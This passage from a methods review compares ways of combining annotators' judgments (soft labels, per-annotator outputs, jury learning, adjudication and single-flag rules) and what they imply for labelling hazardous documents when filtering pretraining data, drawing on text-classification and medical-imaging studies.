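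*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* also draws small panels at random from a large pool. A hazard project would probably use the same few experts throughout, so their habits would not average out. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, had already found that training on one person's label at a time worked better than training on the average, but they used some of the same photographs. Neither study tested fewer than five votes against soft labels on text. Still, the method needs no extra labelling, so a developer who has kept the individual votes can easily try it.

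### Text that divides its readers

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label on text as well as images. They used 3,113 sentence pairs that people had judged for whether one sentence follows from the other, 3,700 texts rated for politeness, and 1,103 of the photographs, chosen to include many disputed ones. They used a large pretrained model to turn each item into a list of numbers, then trained only a small classifier on those numbers, ten times for each kind of label.

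They also measured the distance between the classifier's predictions and the votes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when a classifier gives almost no probability to an answer that some people chose. The table includes the same two measures for the full set of photographs from Gheibi and Ghazizadeh.

| Material | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL distance, majority labels | KL distance, soft labels |
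|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | about 50 | 85.7% | 86.9% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Disputed photographs | about 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Politeness | about 7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.43 | 0.36 |

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, soft labels clearly improved accuracy only on the sentence pairs, which had 100 votes each. They reduced the distance to the votes every time. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32%, but their results give reductions of 13%, 16% and 32%, an average of about 20%.

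The classifiers' uncertainty also matched annotators' disagreement somewhat more closely. On the sentence pairs, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still low. Singh and colleagues measured only accuracy, distance and this correlation, so their results do not show whether soft labels improve recall for any particular class.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, worked under conditions closer to those of a hazard-labelling project. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and asked three native speakers of each dialect to label every comment as sexist or not. The panels split on 34% of the comments, and kappa was 0.53. On 450 clear-cut test comments, every annotator was right at least 95% of the time, yet one member of the Moroccan panel flagged 33% of all comments and another 55%. They apparently agreed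 about the obvious cases but set different thresholds for the others, as experts with different tolerances for risk would.

Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate output for each annotator. They compared the results by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes, here "sexist" and "not sexist". F1 is the harmonic mean of a class's precision and recall. The choice of training method made no clear difference to macro-F1 in any of 16 comparisons, and the averages for single dialects ranged only from 0.751 to 0.755.

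Soft labels and separate outputs brought the scores slightly closer to the vote shares. The average gap was 25.4 percentage points with majority labels, 24.3 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs. But the change was statistically clear in only 5 of the 16 comparisons, and in one of those the gap grew.

Soft labels changed which comments had scores that matched the annotators' votes more than they changed the overall match. They brought scores closer to the votes on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six of eight. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest that soft labels pull all scores towards the middle. The tradeoff is reasonable when a third of the items are contested, but the worse match on unanimous items would matter much more in a pretraining corpus, where experts would unanimously pass nearly every document. A uniform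 shift would preserve the ranking, and a new threshold could correct for it, but the study used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

The study reports miss rates only for models trained on majority labels. These models missed 12–26% of the comments that all three annotators had flagged and 31–56% of those that two had flagged. Without the same figures for soft labels, it is unclear from the study whether models trained on them would have missed fewer.

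Another of Bazaid and Zubiaga's comparisons illustrates why macro-F1 is a poor substitute for recall. On the combined test set, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which they prompted without training it on the comments, scored 0.799, and the better of the two trained models scored 0.771 with majority labels. But GPT-5.6 Terra missed 3–11% of the unanimously sexist comments and flagged 18–23% of the unanimously harmless ones, often religious advice about modesty or neutral debate about gender roles. The trained models flagged only 12–14% of the harmless comments on the combined set, but they tended to miss sexism that was implicit or appeared in the middle of a longer comment. Two hazard filters with similar macro-F1 could likewise differ, with one deleting ordinary virology and the other missing a dangerous paragraph in a long paper.

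Soft-label classifiers were poor at picking out disputed documents for human review. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, the trained models rated the contested one as more uncertain 58–67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 59–60% for a simple word-count model. One soft-label model marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested when only 25% were.

### Asking experts how sure they are

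A vote share leaves out how confident each expert was. Suppose three virologists each think there is a 30% chance that a paper supplies a missing step. If each votes for the more likely answer, all three vote that it doesn't. The paper gets a label of 0 under every rule, and it isn't sent to adjudication because the experts agree. If the developer had asked for probabilities instead, the average would be 0.3.

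Collins and colleagues tested this idea on 1,000 of the photographs. They asked 248 online workers for the most likely category and its probability, an optional second choice, and any categories that were definitely wrong. A classifier trained on about six of these answers per photograph performed roughly as well as one trained on the original 51 votes. Cross-entropy against the crowd's votes was 1.37 with the stated probabilities and 1.33 with the votes.

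Each answer, however, took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a simple vote. Six detailed answers took 192 seconds, about twice as long as the 92 seconds for 51 votes. A shorter version, which kept only the first choice and its probability, would have taken an estimated 77 seconds and performed almost as well. This version is more relevant to hazard labels because a yes-or-no question needs only one probability. The few extra seconds also matter little to an expert who has already spent several minutes reading a paper.

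However, *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) argues that people often find it hard to assign probabilities accurately, so a project that asks experts for them may still need several annotators per item. Collins and colleagues also acknowledge that "50%" may mean different things to different people.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, tried to correct for such differences. They used two text collections, one about attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and the other about the topics of COVID-19 disinformation, with one to six annotators per item. On the vaccine tweets, weighting each vote by the annotator's confidence raised macro-F1 from 0.702 to 0.731, even with hard labels. Turning the weighted votes into soft labels raised macro-F1 by only another 0.006 but cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.107.

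Their correction gives more weight to an annotator's stated confidence if other annotators tend to agree with that person. It helped on the vaccine tweets, where macro-F1 reached 0.752 when annotators' second choices were also used. On the disinformation topics, it reduced macro-F1 from 0.711 to 0.704 and worsened calibration, probably because there were ten categories and annotators had few labelled items in common. Wu and colleagues warn that it can also favour poor annotators who agree with each other. In a hazard project, it could discount the one specialist who recognises a technique, since the generalists would rarely confirm that person's flags.

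Neither study answers the filter developer's main question. Collins and colleagues measured cross-entropy, calibration and resistance to deliberately altered images. Wu and colleagues did not report recall for any class. They tested only on high-confidence items with no known disagreement, so their results do not show how the classifiers handle contested items.

### A separate output for each expert

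Vote shares also leave out who voted. A developer can keep that information by training a model to predict each expert's label separately. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tested three ways of doing this on 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, usually three per post.

The simplest design, an ensemble, trains a complete model for each annotator. This took nearly eight times as long as training one model, and each model learned only from the posts its annotator labelled. The other two designs share one language model, which learns from every post, and add a small output for each annotator. The outputs form a single layer in the "multi-label" version and separate layers, one per annotator, in the "multi-task" version. Training ignores an annotator's output for any post that annotator did not label. A new post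 receives the label predicted by most of the 18 outputs.

Davani and colleagues are unusual in reporting precision and recall for the hateful class. The last column follows from those two figures:

| Model | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 68.8% | 49.5% | about 700 |
| Ensemble | 46.1% | 64.0% | about 260 |
| Multi-label | 50.2% | 66.0% | about 260 |
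| Multi-task | 60.0% | 59.0% | about 420 |

Davani and colleagues prefer the multi-task model because it had the best F1 (0.595, against 0.573 for majority labels). A filter developer might prefer the majority-label model, because for every 1,000 hateful posts the multi-task model missed 88 more, though it also raised about 285 fewer false alarms. At these settings, the majority-label model is the better choice if a miss is more than about 3.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

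The comparison is not quite fair to either model, because the majority-label model flagged many more posts. Requiring fewer of the 18 outputs to flag a post, rather than a majority, would raise the multi-task model's recall, but Davani and colleagues don't report results for the two models at the same false positive rate. They also used majority votes as the reference standard, so a model that correctly followed a well-informed minority would be counted as wrong.

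The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts. In 58% of these cases, only the majority-label model flagged a post that most annotators considered harmless. Most of those posts contained particular words, such as slurs or the names of social groups. In another 22%, only the majority-label model caught a hateful post. If the same pattern held for hazards, using separate outputs would remove fewer harmless papers with alarming vocabulary but miss some dangerous ones that a majority-label model would catch.

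Davani and colleagues suggest recovering misses by flagging posts on which the outputs are divided, even when the majority is "not hateful", because the model was more likely to be wrong on those posts. This amounts to lowering the quorum of predicted votes needed to flag a post, for example from 10 of 18 to 5. They do not report how many harmless posts this would add. Average uncertainty was 0.14 for misses and 0.04 for true negatives, out of a maximum of 0.25, but harmless items are so common in a corpus that even a small uncertain fraction of them could outnumber the misses.

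Rare labels cause a more basic problem, which is that some annotators provide too few positive examples to train on. In Davani and colleagues' second experiment, on emotions in Reddit posts, annotators applied each label to only 1.6–4.0% of posts on average, and some had no positive examples in the training set. The multi-task model beat the majority-label model on two of the six emotions. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, although most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech, similarly gives an output only to the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. At 1% prevalence, an expert who labels 1,000 random documents will see about ten hazardous ones, too few for a model to learn that expert's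 standard. A project with per-expert outputs would need a sample heavily enriched with hazardous documents and a small, stable panel of experts.

### Competitions to predict disagreement

Since 2021, a series of public competitions called Learning With Disagreements has compared such methods on shared data. The first included word-meaning and image tasks with fairly objective answers. The second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks and called training on aggregated labels "obviously inappropriate" for them.

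*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition. Fifteen teams worked on up to four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. One task was to predict the distribution of votes for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer.

The three teams that best predicted the distribution of answers first predicted each annotator's answer and then added them up. The overall winner gave a large language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as would fit in the prompt and asked it to label the next item as that person would. The earlier answers improved its predictions a great deal, but the annotator's age, gender and similar details made almost no difference. This suggests that a hazard project should keep each expert's labelling record, and that a job title such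 as "virologist" may be a poor substitute.

Individual answers were still hard to predict. A baseline that gave every item the most common answer came fifth, ahead of five of the nine ranked teams, three of which had skipped at least one dataset. In the irony dataset, the only one of the four with yes-or-no labels, the winner got 28.9% of the answers wrong and the baseline 31.6%. The baseline gives ironic and sincere replies the same label, so an error rate close to the baseline's is very little evidence of whether a system finds the rarer class. Leonardelli and colleagues report only error rates and distances to the votes, not recall.

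Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the results do not measure how well such a model would predict a new expert's judgment. This would matter if a developer's panel changed between labelling rounds. On the two smallest datasets, the best systems also took the annotators' written explanations of their labels as input, and these will not exist for the millions of unlabelled documents that a filter has to score.

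### Choosing a jury

Once a model can predict each person's labels, the developer can decide whose predictions count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a system for this using 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also given details such as their gender, race and politics.

The user specifies what kind of person should fill each of twelve jury seats. For a new comment, the system draws people from the dataset who match the descriptions, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median verdict, so that one unusual juror or poor prediction has little effect. The jury's composition can depend on the subject, with more women for comments about women, for example. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that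 would reverse a verdict.

Jury learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gave the same answer for everyone. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. With jury learning, those errors were 0.62 and 0.65. A developer could make the same comparison to check whether a hazard classifier predicts the judgments of biosecurity specialists less accurately than those of other biologists.

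Gordon and colleagues then asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse changed an average of 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on divisive comments. The choice of jury therefore has a substantial effect, but the study had no independent standard of toxicity, so it reports neither recall nor false positives and cannot show whether the changed decisions were better.

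Conditional juries are probably the most useful part of the idea for hazard labeling. A developer could give most of the seats to virologists for papers on viruses and to toxicologists for papers on toxins. This would address the weakness of majority voting when only one panel member knows the technique. But a developer with six experts instead of 17,280 raters could not draw 100 different juries, and the verdict would depend heavily on how well the model predicted each expert's labels.

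### Whose judgment removes a document

The perspectivist argument for keeping every annotator's labels is partly about fairness. A majority vote always overrules the minority, even when the minority knows more about the subject or would suffer more from a mistake. Gordon and colleagues argue that training a classifier on majority labels already involves a choice about whose judgment to follow, and that this choice usually goes unnoticed.

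Davani and colleagues also point out that if different panels label different posts, the same phrase can count as hateful in one post and acceptable in another, even when each annotator is perfectly consistent. In a hazard project with twenty experts working in groups of three, two nearly identical protocols could receive opposite majority labels because one group was more cautious. The difference would be noise to a classifier trained on those labels, but a model with an output for each expert could learn that some experts flag more than others, whether or not hazard is a matter of opinion.

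The main difficulty for a filter is that someone must still decide whose judgment removes a document. A social network can, at least in principle, use different juries for different communities, but a model has only one pretraining corpus, so a deleted paper is gone for every user. The developer has to combine the predicted labels into one decision by requiring a majority, acting on a single flag, or giving certain experts more weight. The same options were available for combining the experts' real labels before training.

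Perspectivists can reply that postponing the choice makes it better informed. Before deciding, a developer could apply each expert's predicted standard to a sample of the corpus and see how much virology it would delete. The developer could also change the rule later without paying for new labels. Both advantages depend on the predictions being accurate for rare hazards, which none of these experiments tested.

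Gordon and colleagues recognise that a developer that chooses the jury explicitly could still leave out a relevant group, or use the jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and hold that the organisation remains responsible for the classifier's decisions. A classifier that uses a jury of biosecurity specialists might delete far more documents than one that uses a jury of working virologists. The developer can use documents with trusted labels to check which group judges protocols more accurately, but not to decide how much risk is acceptable. It has to set that level itself and take responsibility for it.

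## Studies that compare adjudication with voting

Most of those training experiments left out adjudication, because online workers rarely meet to discuss their labels. Medical studies compare adjudication with voting more directly. Specialists often disagree about scans and recordings, but testing diagnostic software requires a reference answer, so several teams have recorded specialists' opinions before and after discussion.

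### Eye specialists before and after discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, asked three retina specialists to grade 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Each specialist first graded every photograph alone, on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. The three then discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until they all accepted one grade.

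In the final grades, 210 photographs had at least moderate disease. The majority vote had caught 185 of them, a recall of 88.1%, and had wrongly flagged 10 of the other 1,603. Discussion found the remaining 25, including 22 that the vote had graded as completely healthy. The specialists' individual recall was between 74% and 82%, so voting missed roughly half as many cases as a single specialist.

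That is true only when judged by the panel's final labels. The same three specialists cast the votes and set those labels, and no tissue sample or better scan showed who was right. The 11.9% of cases that the majority "missed" are cases in which the specialists changed their collective verdict after discussion. They did not discuss photographs on which they had agreed from the start, so a photograph in which all three overlooked disease counts as healthy in both sets of labels.

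A separate panel of three ophthalmologists, who were not retina specialists, graded the same photographs. Their majority vote had a recall of 83.8% and a false positive rate of 1.9%. A retina specialist then looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences between the panel's majority grades and the final grades. The most common cause was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (36%), followed by confusion between real disease and artefacts such as dust on the lens (20%). Many of the errors that discussion corrected were therefore oversights. But the retina specialists also found that the official definitions left some cases unclear, and they settled many disputes only after agreeing on more precise definitions.

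A smaller study had results more favorable to voting. Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, compared single readers, majority voting and a senior tie-breaker. Experienced readers graded photographs of 129 eyes on a 12-step scale, and different readers then repeated each procedure. All three procedures gave reproducible grades, with weighted kappas above 0.8, and voting had the highest. However, voting left 11% of the images ungradable, compared with 1.5% under the other two procedures. Hazard labels might avoid this problem, since three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority. The study measured only whether a second set of readers would reach the same grade, not whether the grade was correct, and both sets could make the same mistake.

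### A small adjudicated sample

Krause and colleagues had more than 1.6 million training photographs, too many to discuss individually. They trained their classifier on ordinary labels and adjudicated only a separate set of 3,737 photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set's size. They used the adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as image resolution and network design.

They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a classifier scores a random diseased photograph higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC against adjudicated grades rose from 0.942 for an earlier model to 0.986 for the new one.

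It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the adjudicated sample. The new classifier also had more training data, sharper images and a newer network design, and it combined ten models. Krause and colleagues did not tune a second classifier on majority labels for comparison, and they left the effect of adjudicating the training labels to future work.

There is better evidence that adjudicated labels made improvements in the classifier easier to detect. The last set of changes, made after the switch to sharper images, raised the AUC by 0.026 when measured against adjudicated grades but by only 0.008 against majority grades. A team with only majority labels might have decided that those changes weren't worth making.

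Schaekermann, Law and colleagues report in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* that Guan and colleagues later used the same adjudicated data to compare training methods. Training a separate model for each grader and combining the models' predictions worked better than training one model on majority labels.

A hazard-filter developer could divide the work the same way, by training on cheap labels and adjudicating a sample to choose the settings and threshold. The sample's absolute size matters more than its share of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 198,000 labelled documents, and 0.22% of those would be about 440. If 10% of the 440 were hazardous, the sample would contain only 44 hazardous documents, too few to measure recall precisely. Krause's sample, by comparison, contained 672 photographs with at least moderate disease.

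### One classifier, several recall figures

A classifier's measured performance depends on the reference standard. Krause's earlier model had an AUC of 0.952 against the specialists' majority grades and 0.942 against their adjudicated ones. The effect on recall can be larger. A classifier that reproduced the specialists' majority labels exactly would have a recall of 100% against those labels and 88.1% against the adjudicated ones. If the majority labels were the reference, a classifier that reproduced the adjudicated labels exactly would appear to miss 5% of the positive cases and raise 25 false alarms.

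Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, measured this effect for a condition about as rare as hazardous documents in the running example. They tested an algorithm that looks for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity. Five experts reviewed all 604 recordings, and two more reviewed 382 of them. The algorithm stayed the same throughout:

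| Reference standard | Positive recordings | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers, over all possible trios | 4 to 18 | 71.4% (median) | 6.1% (median) |
| Majority of all reviewers | 8 | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| Only recordings on which at least 80% of reviewers agreed | 2 | 100% | 4.8% |

The number of positive recordings varied more than fourfold depending on which three reviewers were chosen. Measured against the full group, one reviewer identified all eight positive recordings but wrongly flagged 14% of the others, while another identified only one and wrongly flagged none. With so few positives, a single recording can change recall by 12.5 percentage points or more, so the exact figures are unreliable. Some of the researchers work for Ceribell, which makes the algorithm. Neither problem accounts for the differences between groups of three, which come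 from the reviewers' own labels.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when a test leaves out disputed cases. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (2026) deliberately dropped any case on which its two reference readers disagreed, because it had no valid label for such cases. The resulting accuracy applies only to cases that are fairly clear to experts. Testing a hazard filter only on unanimous documents would probably overstate its recall for the same reason. Text classifiers are affected too. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues adjusted a toxic-comment classifier's results for disagreement among annotators, and its AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

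A reference standard can be wrong even when experts agree on it. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of software that detects inflammation at the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the reference standard was a human reading of the same image the software analyzed, or its source was unclear. One commercial product family had a recall of 92.3% when compared with human readings of the same X-rays, but 47.9% when compared with a three-dimensional scan. These figures come from separate studies that differed in other ways, so the reference standard may not account for the whole gap. But a single ordinary X-ray shows only 16–27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirm, so readers can agree with each other and still miss most of the disease. Alkhattab and Bokhary conclude that studies that use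 these readings as the reference standard measure agreement with an unreliable reader.

Hazard labels are also human readings of the same document the classifier sees. A developer who reports that a filter catches 95% of hazardous documents has measured agreement with a particular panel under a particular rule, and should say which. Comparisons between developers need even more care. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025) is a plan for testing software on prostate biopsies in which one lead pathologist regrades samples from several hospitals. This helps separate differences in the software's performance from differences in local grading. A single panel could similarly relabel a sample from each developer's test set.

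### Tie-breakers, discussions and written rounds

"Adjudication" covers several procedures. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging software. A quarter had three or more graders per image, 26% had two and 17% had one, while the number was not given for the rest. Some teams settled disagreements by discussion, some passed the image around until everyone agreed, and others asked a senior clinician to decide.

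Having a senior expert break ties is the cheapest option. In the earlier calculation, this beat a majority vote if the senior expert was more accurate than the first readers. However, it adds only one person's judgment, and the first readers never learn why they disagreed.

Open discussion, as in Krause's study, lets experts point out what others missed and refine their definitions. It also means that experts can be influenced by each other's status and personality.

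Anonymous written rounds are meant to let experts exchange arguments without being influenced by each other's personalities. They derive from the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer questionnaires, give reasons and revise their answers over several rounds, while a facilitator passes on summaries. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, used a web-based version for chest X-rays. Radiologists who disagreed took turns to relabel the image and leave comments, without knowing who the others were. They did not have to be free at the same time, which helps when experts are busy or far apart.

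Some teams combine these procedures. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), three retina specialists labelled images independently, looked again at disputed ones after seeing each other's labels, and left the remaining disputes to a senior ophthalmologist.

The middle step may add little if the specialists see only labels and not reasons. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested this with online workers, who judged whether a sentence stated that someone had lived or died in a particular place. The official guidelines determined the right answer for 25 of the sentences. Workers who discussed their disagreements became more accurate, but those who saw only that others disagreed, or who only reconsidered their answers, did not detectably improve. These last two groups had only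 about 25 workers each, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Duggan and colleagues' study is particularly useful because it had two panels that never communicated. Three radiologists from each panel examined about 1,100 X-rays for six findings, first alone and then in up to two rounds of written discussion. Discussion nearly always increases agreement within a panel, but it has no direct way to make two separate panels agree. Agreement between the panels (alpha) is therefore a fairer test:

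| Finding | Majority vote | Single-flag rule | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Within two rounds, 88% of the disagreements within panels had ended, but adjudication clearly improved agreement between the panels for only two of the six findings. On one X-ray, the radiologists in each panel disagreed about whether there was a collapsed lung. After discussion, one panel decided that there was and the other that there wasn't.

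Adjudication succeeded most clearly with fractures. Radiologists mostly disagreed about them because some had overlooked a subtle break, which they generally accepted once a colleague pointed it out. Disputes over whether a faint sign was significant enough to count tended to last longer. Duggan and colleagues recommend clearer definitions for those findings and suggest that some other findings may need a different type of scan.

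Schaekermann's experiment with online workers found a similar pattern in text. The workers judged the sentences about places and also decided whether product reviews were sarcastic. They discussed disputed items in groups of two or three and could mark an item "irresolvable" at the end. Groups were less likely to agree if their members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence in the text. The odds of agreement were about a ninth as high when every member said that the answer depended on taste as when none did.

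Groups that agreed were more likely to agree on the wrong answer when members thought the item needed more expertise than they had. This is worrying for a panel of generalists reviewing a specialised protocol, since discussion could lead them to agree without making them better informed.

In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) studied 36 experts and 4,543 disputed segments of sleep recordings. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and presentation of the data, and the clarity of the guidelines affected both whether experts disagreed at first and whether they could resolve the disagreement. In earlier face-to-face sessions, some disputes ended as soon as someone changed the display settings, because the experts had been looking at the same signal at different scales. Hazard labellers could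 have a similar problem if one reads a paper's supplementary methods and another reads only the main text.

### Deference, drift and cost

Open discussion in those face-to-face sessions sometimes favoured the expert who was most dominant or seemed most knowledgeable, so the team hid the experts' identities in its later online system.

*Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling* gives an example of why this bias is hard to detect. Three sleep technologists labelled 1,920 segments of recordings, then met to discuss 30 on which they had disagreed. They could have declared any of these irresolvable but reached a unanimous decision on all 30. The outcomes agreed only moderately with the original majority votes (kappa 0.54). One technologist's original labels agreed with the outcomes barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.02), although across all the segments that person had agreed with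 the other two about as well as they agreed with each other. The technologist may have been wrong on the hard cases and learned from the discussion, or may have given in, and the final labels can't be used to distinguish these possibilities without a known right answer.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarisation. In both of Duggan's panels, the number of positive labels rose after discussion for every finding except fluid in the lungs. In Krause's study, the number of photographs labelled with at least moderate disease rose from 195 to 210. These increases could come from experts pointing out disease that others had missed, or from a drift towards caution. The first explanation is more convincing for fractures, because anyone can check the image again. A panel of biosecurity specialists might talk itself into flagging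 routine methods, and nobody could tell from the labels alone.

The 2018 experiment with online workers found some evidence against simple conformity. When two workers started out against one, the group settled on the majority's answer about half the time. The other half includes groups that never agreed, so the result does not show that lone dissenters won as often as they lost.

The extra expert time is easier to estimate. If hazard labellers disagreed as often as the security experts in *CyberDualEval*, two readers with a senior tie-breaker would need about 2.2 readings per document, and three readers with two further rounds of written discussion would need up to 4.6.

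Adjudication can also make labels look more certain than they are. *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) presents MALINT, a collection of 1,600 news articles. A trained annotator and a more expert supervisor independently labelled each article as credible or disinformation. For disinformation, they also selected all that applied from five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. They agreed 85.31% of the time on credibility but only 65.19% on aims.

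The two then discussed their differences, the supervisor labelled the article again, and a senior fact-checker could help with the remaining disputes. By the end, agreement between supervisors exceeded 95% on both tasks. The procedure was designed to produce agreement, and the final figure alone would understate how hard it was to judge the articles' intent. The team labelled articles whose credibility remained in dispute "Hard-to-say" and excluded them from the experiments. Modzelewski and colleagues treat the early agreement figures as a sign of how hard the task was, not as a measure of the final labels' quality.

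Their two tasks loosely resemble the factual and more subjective parts of a hazard judgment, since annotators can check an article's claims against other sources but have to infer its aim. The comparison is imperfect because annotators can choose any combination of five aims, which gives them more ways to disagree than a single choice would.

### Keeping the first votes

Adjudicated datasets can preserve the original disagreement. The MALINT team released the annotations from every stage, and Schaekermann's 2018 dataset includes the workers' original labels, revised labels and conversations. A hazard-labelling project could similarly store each expert's first vote and reasons with the adjudicated label.

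The developer could then apply any of the other rules to the same votes and report the filter's recall against more than one standard. Stored votes would also show where experts may have deferred to a colleague. If one expert's first votes rarely matched the final labels while a senior colleague's nearly always did, someone could review a sample of their discussions. This works only if the experts vote before they see each other's answers, because nobody can reconstruct independent votes afterwards.

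Stored votes do not reduce the work of adjudication or show which label was right. They can also go out of date. If the experts agree on a new definition halfway through the project, the earlier votes will still be based on the old one.

### Hazard labels without a biopsy

A pathologist can sometimes check a doctor's reading against tissue, and a patient's later illness may reveal a missed diagnosis, but hazard labels have no comparable check. Nobody should carry out a dangerous protocol to test it, and after an attack, investigators might never learn which documents had helped. Even if a protocol were known to work, people would still have to judge whether its scientific value justified keeping it.

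Most of the medical studies had no biopsy to check labels against either, so hazard labelling differs from them less than it seems to. Krause and Duggan both relied on experts' readings of the images. Their studies show that discussion changes labels and sometimes makes them more reproducible. The most direct evidence here that discussion makes labels more accurate comes from online workers labelling 25 short sentences, which is very different from virologists labelling research papers.

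The medical results probably apply best to disagreements caused by overlooked content. If one expert notices a dangerous paragraph deep in a long paper, colleagues can read it and check, as the radiologists did with fractures. They can also search the literature to see whether a step is already public. Discussion is less likely to settle differences of principle, like those between the psychiatrists. In those cases, a label may be unanimous only because some experts conceded, and a written policy on acceptable risk would help more than further discussion.

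A developer who doesn't know the correct hazard labels can still test whether adjudicated labels depend on which experts were on the panel. In Duggan's design, two panels adjudicate the same sample of documents without contact. Agreement between them would not prove the labels correct, but frequent disagreement would show that a filter trained on one panel's labels reflects that panel's opinions.

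## Studies of labels set by a single flag

The single-flag rule settles disputes without the expert time that adjudication requires. Medical researchers have long used a version of this rule to decide which papers to read, and several teams have measured its benefits and drawbacks.

### Screening papers for medical reviews

Systematic reviewers try to find and combine every study on a medical question. Database searches return hundreds or thousands of papers, most of them irrelevant, so reviewers start by screening titles and abstracts. Guidance such as *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* recommends that at least two people do this independently. Some teams discuss any paper the two reviewers disagree on. Others keep the paper if either reviewer selects it, then decide after reading the full text.

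In *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020) examined 25 reviews in which either reviewer could advance a paper to full-text screening. On average, 18.1% of papers passed the abstract stage but only 5.5% were included in the final review, so about 70% of the papers that passed were later rejected. Wang and colleagues cite estimates that a reviewer spends 0.9 minutes on an abstract and 7 minutes on a full text. At those speeds, two reviewers screening 1,000 papers would spend a combined 30 hours on abstracts and 42 hours on full texts, with 29 of those 42 hours spent on papers they reject.

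In return, they miss fewer relevant studies. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020), in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, measured the difference in a randomised trial. Gartlehner and colleagues gave 280 volunteers from 60 countries 100 abstracts each and compared their decisions with two published reviews:

| Screening by | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant papers kept |
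|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 13.4% | 20.8% |
| Two reviewers | 2.5% | 31.3% |

These figures fit a rule that keeps a paper if either reviewer votes to include it. If reviewers' errors were independent, pairs would have missed 1.8% of the relevant studies and kept 37.3% of the irrelevant papers. The pairs actually kept clearly fewer irrelevant papers, probably because the two reviewers tended to make mistakes on the same abstracts.

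If 5.5% of papers are relevant, as in the reviews that Wang and colleagues studied, the second reviewer finds about 6 more relevant studies per 1,000 papers and lets through 99 more irrelevant ones. That is about 17 extra irrelevant papers for each extra relevant study. If 1% of papers were relevant, the ratio would be about 95 to 1.

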